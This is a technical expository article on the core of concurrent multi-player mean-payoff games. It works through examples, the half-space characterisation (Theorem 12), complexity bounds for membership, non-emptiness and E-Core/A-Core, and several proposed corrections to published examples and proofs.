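# The core in concurrent mean-payoff games: the work of Julian Gutierrez and co-authors

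## What it means for coalitions to be stable in a mean-payoff game

A concurrent mean-payoff game models players who act forever in a shared environment with finitely many states. In every round, all the players choose an action at the same time, their combined choices move the game to its next state, and each player receives a reward (possibly negative) that depends on the state. Each player wants a high average reward per round over the long run. Computer scientists use these games to model systems of programs or robots whose interests only partly overlap and whose performance is measured by quantities such as throughput or energy use.

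Much research on the model concerns which joint plans are stable if each player decides alone. In *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games*, Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied which plans are stable if players can also make binding agreements and act in groups. Julian Gutierrez (Monash University), Anthony Lin (TU Kaiserslautern), Muhammad Najib (Heriot-Watt University), and Thomas Steeples and Michael Wooldridge (both Oxford) presented the paper at CSL, a European conference on logic in computer science. A full version with the same title (Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues, 2023) contains the longer proofs.

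### The game

The game is played in an arena, which consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, a finite set of states with one start state, and a transition function that takes a state and one action per player and returns the next state. States also carry labels, such as "delivery complete", for describing what happens in a play. An arena becomes a mean-payoff game when each player *i* gets a weight function, which assigns to every state the integer reward that player *i* receives there.

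A strategy specifies a player's action after every possible history of states. Gutierrez and colleagues restrict players to finite-memory strategies, which are those a finite-state machine can carry out. The machine's current internal state determines the action, and after each round the machine moves to a new internal state according to the latest game state. The machine can have any finite number of internal states, but that number is fixed before play begins. A memoryless strategy is simpler and depends only on the current game state. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player, and because nothing in the game is random, a profile determines a single infinite play.

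If a player's rewards along the play are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the player's mean payoff is

lim inf (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁) / n, as n goes to infinity.

The mean payoff is defined with a limit inferior because running averages need not converge. If the rewards come in alternating blocks of zeros and ones, each block twice as long as the last, the average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3, and the limit inferior is the lower value. With finite-memory strategies, the averages always converge. Finitely many machines in a finite arena must eventually return to an earlier combination of states, and from then on the play repeats itself. The mean payoff is then the average reward around the repeating loop, regardless of what happened before it.

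The paper uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of infinite sequences, to state what should happen in a play. Besides "and", "or" and "not", LTL has operators for time. X p means that p holds at the next step, and p U q means that p holds until q does. F p means that p holds now or at some later point, and G p means that p holds from now on, so GF p means that p holds infinitely often. Ordinary verification checks whether such a property holds on some run of a system, or on all of them. Rational verification checks the same for the runs that could arise if the agents pursued their own interests sensibly. A system can pass under one definition of "sensibly" and fail under another.

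### Beneficial deviations and the core

Let σ be the current strategy profile and C a coalition, which can be any non-empty set of players, including a single player or everybody. A joint strategy τ for C is a beneficial deviation from σ if

payᵢ(τ, ρ) > payᵢ(σ) for every member i of C and every behaviour ρ of the players outside C.

The core is the set of profiles from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation. A deviation is beneficial if it makes every member of the coalition strictly better off, however the players outside the coalition respond. So whenever a coalition deviates from a core profile, the outsiders have some response that leaves at least one member no better off than before. The grand coalition of all players has no outsiders, so it has a beneficial deviation exactly when there is a play that every player strictly prefers.

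Nash equilibrium is the standard notion of stability for players who act alone. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no single player can do better by switching strategy while all the others keep theirs. Under the core, groups can deviate too, and deviators must take into account that the others may change their behaviour in response. Allowing groups to deviate makes stability harder to achieve, while allowing outsiders to respond makes it easier, so neither the core nor the set of Nash equilibria contains the other. A game with two robots shows both effects.

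### Two robots, two tasks

Gutierrez and colleagues open with an arena of three states, m, l and r. Play starts in m, where each of two players chooses L or R. If both choose L, play moves to l; if both choose R, it moves to r; if they disagree, it stays in m. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 at each visit to l, player 2 gets a reward of 1 at each visit to r, and all other rewards are 0. The game can represent two robots with two tasks, each of which needs both robots but rewards only one of them.

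The paper gives each player a payoff of 1/4 for visiting l and r in turn, so a full round must take four steps (m, l, m, r), with both l and r leading back to m. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) states this explicitly for a warehouse version of the same arena.

Suppose player 1 always chooses L and player 2 always chooses R. They never agree, so the play never leaves m and both earn 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by deviating alone. If player 1 switched to R, the play would move to r, where only player 2 is rewarded. Similarly, if player 2 switched to L, only player 1 would be rewarded. The profile is not in the core, because the two players can switch to alternation together and get 1/4 each.

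Players need memory to alternate between the tasks. A memoryless player makes the same choice at every visit to m, so two memoryless players serve one task forever or none at all. A machine with two states, "L is due" and "R is due", is enough if it switches state each time the due task is done.

The whole core of this game can be worked out by hand. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two payoffs.

- *What is possible.* The play has to pass through m between any two rewards, so at most half of all steps pay anybody anything, and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/2. If the players never disagree and send a share *a* of their trips to l, they get a/2 and (1 − a)/2. Any rational share from 0 to 1 will do.
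- *One player alone.* Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by always choosing R, and player 1 can do the same to player 2 with L. No payoff in the game is below 0, so a single player never has a beneficial deviation from anything.
- *Both together.* If x₁ + x₂ is less than 1/2, the players can split the missing amount equally and both gain. If the sum is exactly 1/2, a gain for both would push it above 1/2, which is impossible.

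So the core consists of exactly those profiles with x₁ + x₂ = 1/2. One is equal alternation, with payoffs (1/4, 1/4). Another is the profile in which both players always choose L, with payoffs (1/2, 0). Player 2 cannot do better there by refusing to cooperate, since that also yields 0.

That end point contradicts two published remarks about the example. In the full version of the mean-payoff paper, Gutierrez and colleagues say that every profile in this core satisfies GF l ∧ GF r, meaning that both tasks get done infinitely often. In *Verification of Cooperative and Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games*, a set of slides on the same work, Najib repeats this and adds that every core profile requires memory. But the profile in which both players always choose L is in the core, never visits r, and is memoryless. Every core profile does satisfy the weaker property GF (l ∨ r), meaning that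 some task gets done infinitely often. Among finite-memory core profiles, the stronger property holds exactly when both players earn something. The mistake affects only an illustration, and none of the paper's theorems depends on it. The core guarantees only that the players leave no joint gain unused, so the mistake is easy to make if one expects a cooperative notion of stability to share out the gains.

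Membership in the core depends only on the payoffs, because the definition compares a deviation with what players currently earn. Nash equilibrium also depends on how the players' strategies respond to a deviation. Suppose the robots alternate by counting the rounds spent in m, choosing L in the first, R in the second, L in the third and so on, whether or not anything got done. Player 1 can then raise its payoff from 1/4 to 1/3 by always choosing L, which makes the play repeat the sequence m, l, m. This deviation no longer benefits player 1 if player 2 waits for r before choosing L again.

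| Joint plan | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium | In the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 always L, player 2 always R | (0, 0) | yes | no |
| Alternate, each waiting for the task that is due | (1/4, 1/4) | yes | yes |
| Alternate by counting rounds in m | (1/4, 1/4) | no | yes |
| Both always L | (1/2, 0) | yes | yes |

The counting plan stays in the core because player 2 *could* answer player 1's trick by choosing R forever, which would reduce player 1's payoff to 0. This holds whether or not player 2 would actually do so.

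### What the outsiders will do

In the textbook model of cooperative games, what a coalition can earn depends only on who is in it. In a concurrent game it also depends on how everyone else behaves, which economists call an externality, and there is no agreed definition of the core for games with externalities. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, Gutierrez, Kraus and Wooldridge (2019) explain that they did not hold the outsiders' strategies fixed because players who can make agreements will respond together when others deviate. That response cannot be predicted in general, so a coalition that wants to be sure of a gain has to plan for the worst one. Economists call the set of outcomes from which no coalition can deviate with a guaranteed gain the α-core, and the mean-payoff paper uses the same definition.

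Najib's warehouse version shows how much the assumption can matter. A third agent, representing other traffic, may block the aisle when the robots are at m. If the robots are blocked or disagree, they go to a recovery state that gives each of them −1, and the aisle is then always clear for their next attempt. A delivery is worth 4. (Najib interprets the two payoffs as service to two production lines, but here they are the robots' own.) Suppose the aisle is always clear but the robots carelessly disagree at every second visit to m. A cycle then takes five steps and gives each robot 4 − 1 = 3, or 3/5 per step. If the traffic kept the aisle clear, steady alternation would raise this to 1 each. But if the traffic blocked the aisle at every chance, alternation would give only 1/3 each, and Najib proves that no joint strategy can guarantee both robots more than that. Under the worst-case definition,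 the two robots therefore have no beneficial deviation from their careless play.

One objection to this definition of stability is that it can rely on threats that players have no reason to carry out. Gutierrez and colleagues raise it themselves, using a game in which each of two players either wins or loses. If both play a, player 1 wins. If player 1 plays a and player 2 plays b, player 2 wins. If player 1 plays b, nobody wins. The outcome (a, a) is in the core because player 1 could respond to player 2's switch to b by also playing b, so that player 2 would gain nothing. But player 1 would gain nothing from this response either, since player 1 loses whenever player 2 plays b.

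They reply with a second definition, which counts only credible responses, meaning those in which everyone who was winning before the deviation still wins after it. A coalition of current losers has a "strong" beneficial deviation if all its members win both when the outsiders carry on as before and against every credible response. The strong core is the set of outcomes without such a deviation. It is a subset of the ordinary core, since a deviation that works against all responses also works against the credible ones. In the example, (a, a) is in the ordinary core but not the strong core, because once player 2 plays b, player 1 loses whatever happens and so has no credible response.

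This verdict is debatable. After player 2 switches, player 1 has already lost and would be no worse off for spoiling player 2's win. The threat fails the test only because the test compares player 1's result with the original outcome rather than with what player 1 could still get. Someone who expects a little spite from agents with nothing to lose would still count (a, a) as stable. Gutierrez and colleagues offer the definition as one option among many.

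They state it only for win-or-lose goals, but it translates naturally to payoffs, where a response is credible if no outsider ends up with less than before. For the two robots, this rules out the counting plan, because player 2 cannot get back to 1/4 once player 1 keeps choosing L. The stable payoffs do not change. Every division of 1/2 is still stable as long as each player waits for the task that is due, and so is (1/2, 0), since player 1 needs no threat there and can keep choosing L. Player 2's bad deal therefore does not come from the pessimism of the α-core.

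Other solution concepts make different assumptions about how the outsiders behave. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition can gain by deviating while the outsiders keep their strategies fixed. In the β-core, the outsiders choose their punishment first and the deviators then respond to it. In the γ-core, the outsiders split up and each responds in its own interest. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, the extended journal version of the 2019 paper, Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023) judge the β- and γ-cores less natural and leave them for later study.

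### When players only win or lose

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that, under the worst-case definition, the core is never empty if every player cares only whether its goal, an LTL formula, comes true. This is a clear benefit of the definition, at least for such simple goals.

The proof builds a stable profile step by step. Start from any profile and look at the losers. If no group of losers can force all of its members' goals against every behaviour of the rest, the profile is already in the core. Otherwise let such a group adopt the strategy that forces its goals. Its members now win no matter what anybody else does, so they will never want to leave. Then look at the remaining losers and repeat. Each round adds at least one player to those with a guaranteed win, so the process stops after at most as many rounds as there are players. (The published proof counts a shrinking set of losers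 instead, which is not quite right, since a player who was winning by luck can start to lose when a group changes course. Counting the guaranteed winners repairs the argument.)

The strong core, by contrast, can be empty. The 2019 paper showed that it has a member in every two-player game but left larger games open. The 2023 article extends the result to three players and shows that it fails for four. An automated search found a four-player counterexample with six end states, one for each possible pair of winners. For every outcome of this game, some coalition has a credible reason to deviate.

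The proof for the ordinary core depends on a player who has won having nothing more to gain. Najib makes the same point, that with win-or-lose goals the standard a deviation must meet is fixed in advance, whereas with mean payoffs it depends on the strategy profile being considered. A player guaranteed an average of 1 may still leave for partners who offer 2. With three or more players, such offers can form a cycle, so the core of a mean-payoff game may be empty.

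## How the core is described with linear inequalities

If every player simply wins or loses, a logical formula can describe the core. Gutierrez and colleagues give one in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, using alternating-time temporal logic (ATL*). This logic extends LTL with statements of the form ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, which mean that coalition C has a joint strategy that makes ψ true whatever the other players do. Some core profile has a property φ exactly when there is a set W of players such that

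- all the players together can produce a play that has property φ and in which W is exactly the set of winners, and
- no group L of losers can force the goals of all its members, so ⟨⟨L⟩⟩(all goals of L) is false for every such L.

The list of losers is the only feature of the play that affects the second condition. There are finitely many such lists, so the formula can cover them all.

With mean payoffs, no such finite list exists, because the payoffs a deviating coalition must beat depend on the profile. Najib extends ATL* with payoff guarantees and shows where the win-or-lose formula fails. The extended logic can express that a coalition has a single strategy that makes ψ true and also guarantees its members certain average payoffs, such as 1/3 for each warehouse robot. But these thresholds are fixed numbers in the formula. Adapting the win-or-lose formula would require thresholds equal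 to the payoffs of the profile being tested, and the syntax has no term for those. This rules out a direct translation, but Najib leaves open whether some other formula of the logic expresses the existence of a core profile.

The test is straightforward for a fixed list of payoffs x. Once a coalition commits to a finite-memory strategy, the outsiders move in a finite graph, and the worst they can do to any one member is to repeat one of finitely many cycles. So a strategy that always gives member i more than xᵢ always gives at least some fixed rational number above xᵢ. Gutierrez and colleagues then use geometry instead of logic to handle all possible x at once.

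### What a coalition can guarantee

For each coalition C, they first convert the game into a contest between two sides, C and everybody else. In each round, C chooses actions for all its members, and the outsiders then choose theirs. Moving second gives the outsiders no extra power, because a beneficial deviation already has to withstand every response, including one designed against it. (As Najib points out, this relies on strategies being deterministic. If C randomised, outsiders who saw its actual choice would have a real advantage.)

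A vector x, with one number for each member of C, is enforceable if C has a joint strategy that guarantees every member i a payoff of at least xᵢ, whatever the outsiders do. The set of enforceable vectors is called val(C). If a vector is in val(C), so is every lower one.

1. If the outsiders can stop C from securing a vector, they can do so with a memoryless strategy. There are only finitely many of those.
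2. Once the outsiders have fixed a memoryless strategy, C alone steers the play through a graph. The play eventually stays in one component, meaning a set of states that can all reach one another. There C can repeat the simple cycles (those that visit no state twice) in any proportions. Its payoffs are then a weighted average of the cycles' average rewards, so the possible payoffs fill the convex hull of finitely many points.
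3. C may choose the component, but it has to be ready for every strategy of the outsiders.

Together these give a formula that the paper takes from Romain Brenguier and Jean-François Raskin:

val(C) = ⋂ over τ ⋃ over S ↓conv{average rewards of the simple cycles in S}.

Here τ runs through the outsiders' memoryless strategies, S runs through the components that C can reach against τ, conv stands for the convex hull, and ↓ adds all lower vectors. Each set ↓conv{…} is a polyhedron, the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. Finite unions and intersections of polyhedra can be rewritten as a finite union of polyhedra, so val(C) has that form too. Lemma 6 of the paper shows that the length in bits of the numbers in each inequality is polynomial in the size of the game, although there can still be a great many polyhedra.

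The game with two robots and no traffic needs only one polyhedron for the pair. The game's simple cycles are m alone, m–l and m–r, with average rewards (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2). So val({1, 2}) consists of the points with x₁ ≤ 1/2, x₂ ≤ 1/2 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/2.

The intersection over τ starts to matter in the warehouse. If the traffic always blocks the aisle, the useful cycles have payoffs (1, −1/3) and (−1/3, 1), and the robots can enforce exactly the vectors with x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2/3. Their careless play gives them (3/5, 3/5), which lies well outside this set, so they have no beneficial deviation.

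### From guarantees to the core

Suppose the payoffs of C's members strictly satisfy every inequality of one of the polyhedra in val(C). Then we can raise every member's payoff slightly and stay within the polyhedron. C can also enforce this higher payoff vector, so it has a beneficial deviation. For a core profile, each polyhedron must therefore have at least one inequality a·x ≤ b for which the actual payoffs satisfy a·x ≥ b (Lemma 9).

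The argument also works in reverse. Each polyhedron contains all vectors below any of its points, so none of the coefficients in a is negative. If a deviation leads to a vector in the polyhedron that is strictly better for every member, the old payoffs therefore satisfy all the inequalities strictly. So if the old payoffs violate one of the inequalities or meet it with equality, no deviation to a vector in that polyhedron can be strictly better for every member.

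For the two robots without traffic, the inequalities give the same core as the one found by hand. Each robot alone can guarantee only 0, so x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. For the pair, at least one of x₁ ≥ 1/2, x₂ ≥ 1/2 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1/2 must hold. The possible payoffs that meet these conditions are exactly those with x₁ + x₂ = 1/2 and neither number negative.

Theorem 12 extends this to any number of players. The core is non-empty if and only if someone can choose a set I of half-spaces such that

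- I contains at least one bounding half-space from every polyhedron of every coalition, and
- at least one polyhedron of the grand coalition contains a point on the far side of all the half-spaces in I.

An inequality for a coalition C restricts only the payoffs of C's members. By Lemma 10, the grand coalition can give those members anything that C can guarantee them, because C's strategy and any behaviour of the other players together form a joint plan for all players. Each coalition's demand can therefore be met on its own, and the core is empty only if the demands of different coalitions conflict.

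Trying every possible I would take too long, but the theorem also limits how complicated a solution has to be. For any suitable I, the solutions form a polyhedron whose inequalities all have short coefficients. If such a polyhedron is non-empty, it contains a point with short coordinates, however many inequalities define it. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude in Theorem 13 that a non-empty core always contains a profile whose payoffs can be written in polynomially many bits. Their algorithms guess such a payoff vector and then test it.

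### Three players, three competing offers

With two players, the demands can always be met together, provided that the players can attain the best payoffs in val({1, 2}), not merely approach them. Let v₁ and v₂ be the most that each player can guarantee alone. If both play the strategies that guarantee these payoffs, they get at least v₁ and v₂. From there they can move to a joint plan that still gives them at least v₁ and v₂ and that no other plan improves on for both. That plan is in the core. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* gives a longer version of this argument and a three-player game with an empty core.

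In this game, each of the three players chooses H or T in the start state, which pays everyone −1. Six of the eight combinations lead to an end state, where the play stays forever. The other two, (H, T, T) and (T, H, H), keep the play in the start state. Each pair of players can force the play into one of the end states, whatever the third player chooses.

| Pair | Forces by playing | Payoffs of players 1, 2, 3 | A core payoff needs |
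|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | H and H | (2, 1, 0) | x₁ ≥ 2 or x₂ ≥ 1 |
| 2 and 3 | T and H | (0, 2, 1) | x₂ ≥ 2 or x₃ ≥ 1 |
| 1 and 3 | T and T | (1, 0, 2) | x₁ ≥ 1 or x₃ ≥ 2 |

At (2, 1, 0), players 2 and 3 can leave for (0, 2, 1), where both get more. From there, players 1 and 3 can leave for (1, 0, 2), and then players 1 and 2 can return to (2, 1, 0). Each end state fails to meet one pair's demand, and staying in the start state meets none of the three, so no choice of half-spaces has a solution and the core is empty.

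The mean-payoff paper then changes the reward in the start state to 1 for everyone, which makes (1, 1, 1) possible. One choice of inequalities is x₂ ≥ 1 from the first row of the table, x₃ ≥ 1 from the second and x₁ ≥ 1 from the third. A single player can now guarantee 0, which adds only xᵢ ≥ 0. The grand coalition has four polyhedra, one below each possible outcome, and the three inequalities chosen from the table cover all of them. The only possible outcome that satisfies all the inequalities is (1, 1, 1), so the profile in which the players stay in the start state forever is in the core. Each pair can still force its favourite end state, but one of its members would get only 1 there and so has no reason to deviate.

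These examples also show that the core differs from Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. In the original game, all three end states are Pareto optimal and none is stable, which proves Proposition 5. Proposition 4 covers the opposite case, a stable outcome that is not Pareto optimal. Its proof uses a game in which player 1 always gets the same payoff. Player 2 gets 1 if both players choose L, −1 if only player 2 switches to R, and more than 1 if both choose R. Player 2 would do better if both switched, but player 1 would gain nothing, so the pair has no beneficial deviation and (L, L) is in the core.

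In textbook cooperative games with transferable payoffs, player 2 would offer player 1 a share of the gain, and every core outcome is Pareto optimal. In concurrent mean-payoff games, rewards are attached to states, and players cannot transfer them.

### Where finite memory falls short

Theorem 12 has a gap at the boundary. Gutierrez and colleagues allow only finite-memory strategies, but the formula for val(C) describes what a coalition can guarantee with perfect recall, where strategies may depend on the whole history. What C can guarantee may differ between the two cases when it mixes cycles that share no state, because a finite-memory strategy has to spend a fixed share of its rounds travelling between them.

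A slightly changed version of the three-player game, not considered in the paper, shows the effect. In this version, (H, T, T) and (T, H, H) lead to a hub where every player's payoff is 0. From the hub, the players can go to three rooms with payoffs of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) per round. They can stay in a room as long as they like, but they have to return to the hub before entering another. Unless all three players agree on every step in the hub and the rooms, the play moves to a sink where they all get 0 forever.

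The demands of the three pairs stay the same, because the third player can ruin any plan that uses the rooms. For the grand coalition, the rooms add a polyhedron with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 3 among its inequalities. We can again choose x₁ ≥ 1, x₂ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 1, and choose x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 3 for the new polyhedron. The point (1, 1, 1) satisfies all four inequalities and lies in the new polyhedron, so the core is non-empty by Theorem 12.

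But no finite-memory profile is in the core. If the players spend k rounds in each room, a full tour takes 3k + 3 rounds and pays each of them k/(k + 1) on average, so they would all prefer to stay k + 1 rounds. The same holds for any finite-memory plan that keeps using more than one room, because it visits the hub at a fixed rate. The three payoffs then add up to less than 3, and longer stays can give everybody more. If the play settles in one room, the two players who earn nothing there can force an end state that pays both of them. Each of the original end states is as unstable as before, and all the players want to leave the sink.

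With perfect recall, the players can lengthen their stays by one round on every tour. The share of time in the hub then tends to zero, and each player's average tends to 1. The stays must grow gradually, because if they doubled on every tour, the averages would keep oscillating and their limit inferior would be below 1. This profile is in the core. The three players cannot all gain, because their payoffs never add up to more than 3. Any pair that deviates has a member who gets at most 1, and a single player can guarantee only 0.

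The proof of Theorem 12 takes a vector in the grand coalition's set and infers that some strategy profile gives payoffs at least that high. This inference is valid for perfect-recall strategies, and the theorem holds for them as stated. The inference can fail for finite-memory strategies, so for them only one direction of the theorem holds, namely that if the core is non-empty, suitable half-spaces exist. The proof of Theorem 13 has the same gap, since finite-memory players may be able to approach the short vector it finds but not reach it.

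Najib's results on memory show that the gap between finite memory and perfect recall is narrow. In a game with one player and two states, one with payoff 0 and the other with payoff 1, the player has to visit the payoff-0 state infinitely often. With finite memory, the player can average up to 1 − 1/k by repeating a cycle of k steps, and longer cycles bring the average closer to 1, but only perfect recall reaches 1. For payoff guarantees without a temporal condition, Najib shows that finite-memory and perfect-recall strategies can differ only on the Pareto boundary, the outer edge of the enforceable set. This difference can matter for the core, whose payoffs always lie on the outer edge of what the grand coalition can achieve, since otherwise everyone could gain.

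The guarantee that two-player games have a non-empty core also depends on perfect recall. Suppose each player first chooses to go in or stay out. A player who stays out earns 1 per round forever, and one who goes in alone earns 0. If both go in, they find a hub and two rooms paying (3, 0) and (0, 3), with the same rules as before. With perfect recall, they can get 3/2 each, and this is stable. With finite memory, the core is empty. The players can improve any plan that uses both rooms by staying longer in each. If they use only one room, one player earns nothing and would do better by staying out. If both stay out, they would do better by going in together.

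A weaker version of Theorem 12 holds for finite memory. If the inequalities have a solution, then for every ε > 0 there is a finite-memory profile from which no coalition can deviate and guarantee every member a gain of more than ε. In the three-player game, stays of 99 rounds give every player a payoff of 0.99, and no coalition can deviate and guarantee every member more than an extra 0.01.

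## Algorithms for checking the core, and their cost

The algorithms of Gutierrez and colleagues guess a few short objects, such as a coalition or a list of payoffs, and then check them. The difficulty of a question depends largely on how many layers of guessing answering it takes.

A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly (in polynomial time), so "yes" means that *there is* a certificate that passes. It is in coNP if every "no" has such a certificate, so "yes" means that *all* candidates pass a quick test. The polynomial hierarchy covers questions that alternate "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times. Questions in Σ₂ have the form "there is an A such that for all B, a quick check succeeds". Σ₃ adds another "there is" at the end, and Π₃ has the form "for all, there is, for all". PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve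 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it corresponds to alternating "there is" and "for all" with no fixed limit on the number of alternations. Most researchers believe these classes all differ. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

### Can any coalition do better?

The basic problem, called Dominated, takes a state s and a list of payoffs x. The task is to decide whether some coalition, starting from s, can guarantee each member more than that member's payoff in x. Algorithm 1 guesses a coalition C and a better payoff for each member, then checks whether C can enforce these payoffs.

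Checking whether a coalition C can enforce given payoffs is in coNP. If C cannot enforce them, the outsiders have a memoryless strategy that prevents it, which can be written as a table with one action per state. Given the table, a computer can work out in polynomial time what C can still achieve. The answer to Dominated is therefore "yes" exactly when there is a coalition with better payoffs that it can achieve for all memoryless strategies of the outsiders. This puts Dominated in Σ₂.

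### Is a given plan stable?

A designer may already have a strategy profile and want to know whether any coalition has a beneficial deviation from it. The hard part is finding the profile's payoffs. Once we know them, we only need to solve Dominated at the start state.

The players' machines can act together as a binary counter, with each player storing one bit. Twenty players with two internal states each can pass through more than a million combinations before the play repeats, and each further player doubles that number. The cycle can therefore be exponentially longer than the description of the profile. Algorithm 2 guesses a configuration (a game state plus every player's internal state) on the cycle and runs the profile until that configuration has occurred twice, storing only the current configuration and running totals rather than the whole cycle. This takes polynomial memory but possibly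 exponential time, so the problem is in PSPACE. Membership, which asks whether the profile is in the core, is also in PSPACE because it is the same question with "yes" and "no" swapped.

### Is anything stable?

To test whether the core is non-empty, Algorithm 3 guesses payoffs x that the grand coalition can enforce and calls Dominated once. If no coalition can beat x, the answer is yes. Written out, there is an x such that for all coalitions and better offers, there is a reply by the outsiders that defeats the offer. This puts the problem in Σ₃. (With finite memory, a "yes" can be wrong in boundary cases such as the game with three rooms, where the players can approach x but not reach it.)

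Deciding whether any stable plan exists (non-emptiness) is therefore easier than checking a given plan (membership), assuming that Σ₃ and PSPACE differ. Algorithm 3 decides non-emptiness without building a plan. It works with payoffs, which are short by Theorem 13, whereas a membership test has to work out what the compactly written machines in the given plan will do.

### Which properties hold in the core?

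In rational verification, E-Core is the problem of deciding whether some core outcome satisfies a property φ, and A-Core is the problem of deciding whether all of them do. Every core outcome satisfies φ exactly when none satisfies "not φ", so one algorithm can solve both problems.

Algorithm 4 guesses payoffs x and a set S of states. It checks that no coalition can beat x from any state in S, deletes all other states, and searches the remaining graph for a play that satisfies φ and gives every player at least x. For LTL properties the search takes polynomial memory, so both problems are in PSPACE. They are also PSPACE-hard, because when all rewards are 0, every profile is in the core and E-Core becomes ordinary LTL verification.

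In the two-robot game, for example, the algorithm can guess x = (1/2, 0) and S = {m, l}, then find the play m, l, m, l, …, so it correctly answers that not every core outcome satisfies GF l ∧ GF r.

In other games, the algorithm can give wrong answers. It rejects a play if a coalition could gain from *any* state along it, but the definition of the core considers only deviations from the start. A two-player game that is not in the paper separates the two:

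- Player 2 moves first and either exits, which gives both players 0 forever, or passes the move to player 1.
- Player 1 then either shares, which gives both players 1 forever, or grabs, which gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 nothing.

Passing and then sharing is in the core because no outcome gives both players more than 1, and neither player can guarantee more than 0 alone from the start. Player 1 can't because player 2 could exit. But once player 1 has the move, player 1 can guarantee 2, so Algorithm 4 deletes that state for every x that sharing could satisfy. It then wrongly reports that no core outcome ends in sharing, and the corresponding A-Core test wrongly reports that player 1 grabs in every core outcome.

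The fix is to call Dominated only at the start state and then search the whole graph. Suppose the search finds a play that gives every player at least x. A coalition that could beat this play's payoffs could also beat x, which the call to Dominated has ruled out, so the play belongs to a core profile. This needs no more calls to Dominated than before, and the complexity bounds stay the same. It also agrees with a lemma in *Mean-Payoff Games with ω-Regular Specifications* (Gutierrez, Steeples and Wooldridge, 2022), in which core plays are tested against what each coalition can guarantee from the start state.

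Checking every state is correct for Nash equilibrium, because player 2 follows the plan until player 1 visibly departs from it, so player 1 can grab. Under the core's worst-case definition, player 2 may exit before player 1 has done anything. A designer who worries about agreements being broken halfway might prefer to check every state, but that stricter test corresponds to a different notion of stability from the core.

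### Cheaper properties: GR(1)

Much of the cost of E-Core comes from LTL. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form

(GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₘ) → (GF θ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF θₙ),

where each ψ and θ describes a single state. It suits requirements such as "if the aisle is clear infinitely often, both deliveries happen infinitely often". A play satisfies the formula if it visits every θ infinitely often, or if it visits some ψ only finitely often.

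Linear programs can now replace the LTL search. Each edge e of the graph gets a variable zₑ ≥ 0, which stands for how often a repeating cycle uses that edge. The constraints are:

- at least one edge is in use, and every state is entered as often as it is left;
- for each player i, the sum of zₑ · (wᵢ(e) − xᵢ) over all edges is at least 0, where wᵢ(e) is player i's reward at the state where e begins, so that the average is at least xᵢ;
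- the cycle visits every θ or, in a separate program for each ψ, avoids that ψ.

For the two robots, let x = (1/4, 1/4) and require both tasks. One solution uses each of the four edges m→l, l→m, m→r and r→m once. Player 1 gets 3/4 from l and −1/4 from each of the other three edges, which sums to 0.

As printed, the programs can also accept disconnected cycles. For example, suppose the players choose between two end states, p and q, and can never leave the one they reach. Giving each end state's loop the value 1 satisfies every constraint for GF p ∧ GF q, although no play visits both. Deleting any states to be avoided and then solving a separate program for each reachable component fixes this. The 2022 article has a similar linear program and assumes such a connected graph from the start. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so E-Core for GR(1) is no harder than non-emptiness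 and is in Σ₃, while A-Core is in Π₃.

### Why the problems are this hard

Gutierrez and colleagues translate known hard problems into games to show that their bounds are tight. Three of these translations fail as printed, but other translations give the same bounds.

For Dominated, they start from formulas of the form "there are truth values for x₁, x₂, … such that for all truth values of y₁, y₂, …, at least one clause is true". Each clause joins three literals (variables or negated variables) with "and". Deciding whether such a formula is true is Σ₂-complete. But only one coalition matters in their game, namely everybody except a single opponent. For a fixed coalition, Dominated is in coNP, because it is enough to test whether the coalition can guarantee x plus some fixed tiny amount. The game therefore cannot capture the opening "there are", unless Σ₂ and coNP coincide. It gives the wrong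 answer for

(x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬y₁) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬y₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ y₁ ∧ y₂).

This formula is false, but the coalition can still guarantee its members 0, which beats the −1 they are compared with.

In a working translation, the choice of coalition encodes the x's. Each xₖ has two players, one for "true" and one for "false". The payoffs to beat are −1 for everyone except the opponent, who always gets 0 and so never gains. The opponent starts by choosing one of two tests.

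- *Consistency.* The opponent names a variable xₖ. Another player, the referee, must then give −1 forever to one of that variable's two players and 0 to everyone else. A coalition that contains both players fails this test.
- *Truth.* The referee picks a clause, and the opponent disputes one of its literals. If it is an x-literal, the matching player either keeps the play there, with 0 for everybody, or sends it to a sink that pays −1. If it is a y-literal, one player pays a penalty and another receives the same amount, with the roles reversed for the opposite literal. The referee then picks again.

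The referee and the players who incur penalties can also send the play to the sink, so the coalition needs them as members. If some choice of y's makes every remaining clause false, the opponent can always dispute according to that choice and push some member's average down to −1. Otherwise, an opponent who disputes in a fixed way must dispute either an x-literal whose player is a member, or both yₖ and ¬yₖ for some k, in two different clauses. In the second case, the referee can alternate between those two clauses so that the penalties cancel. A coalition can therefore guarantee all its members more than −1 exactly when the formula is true.

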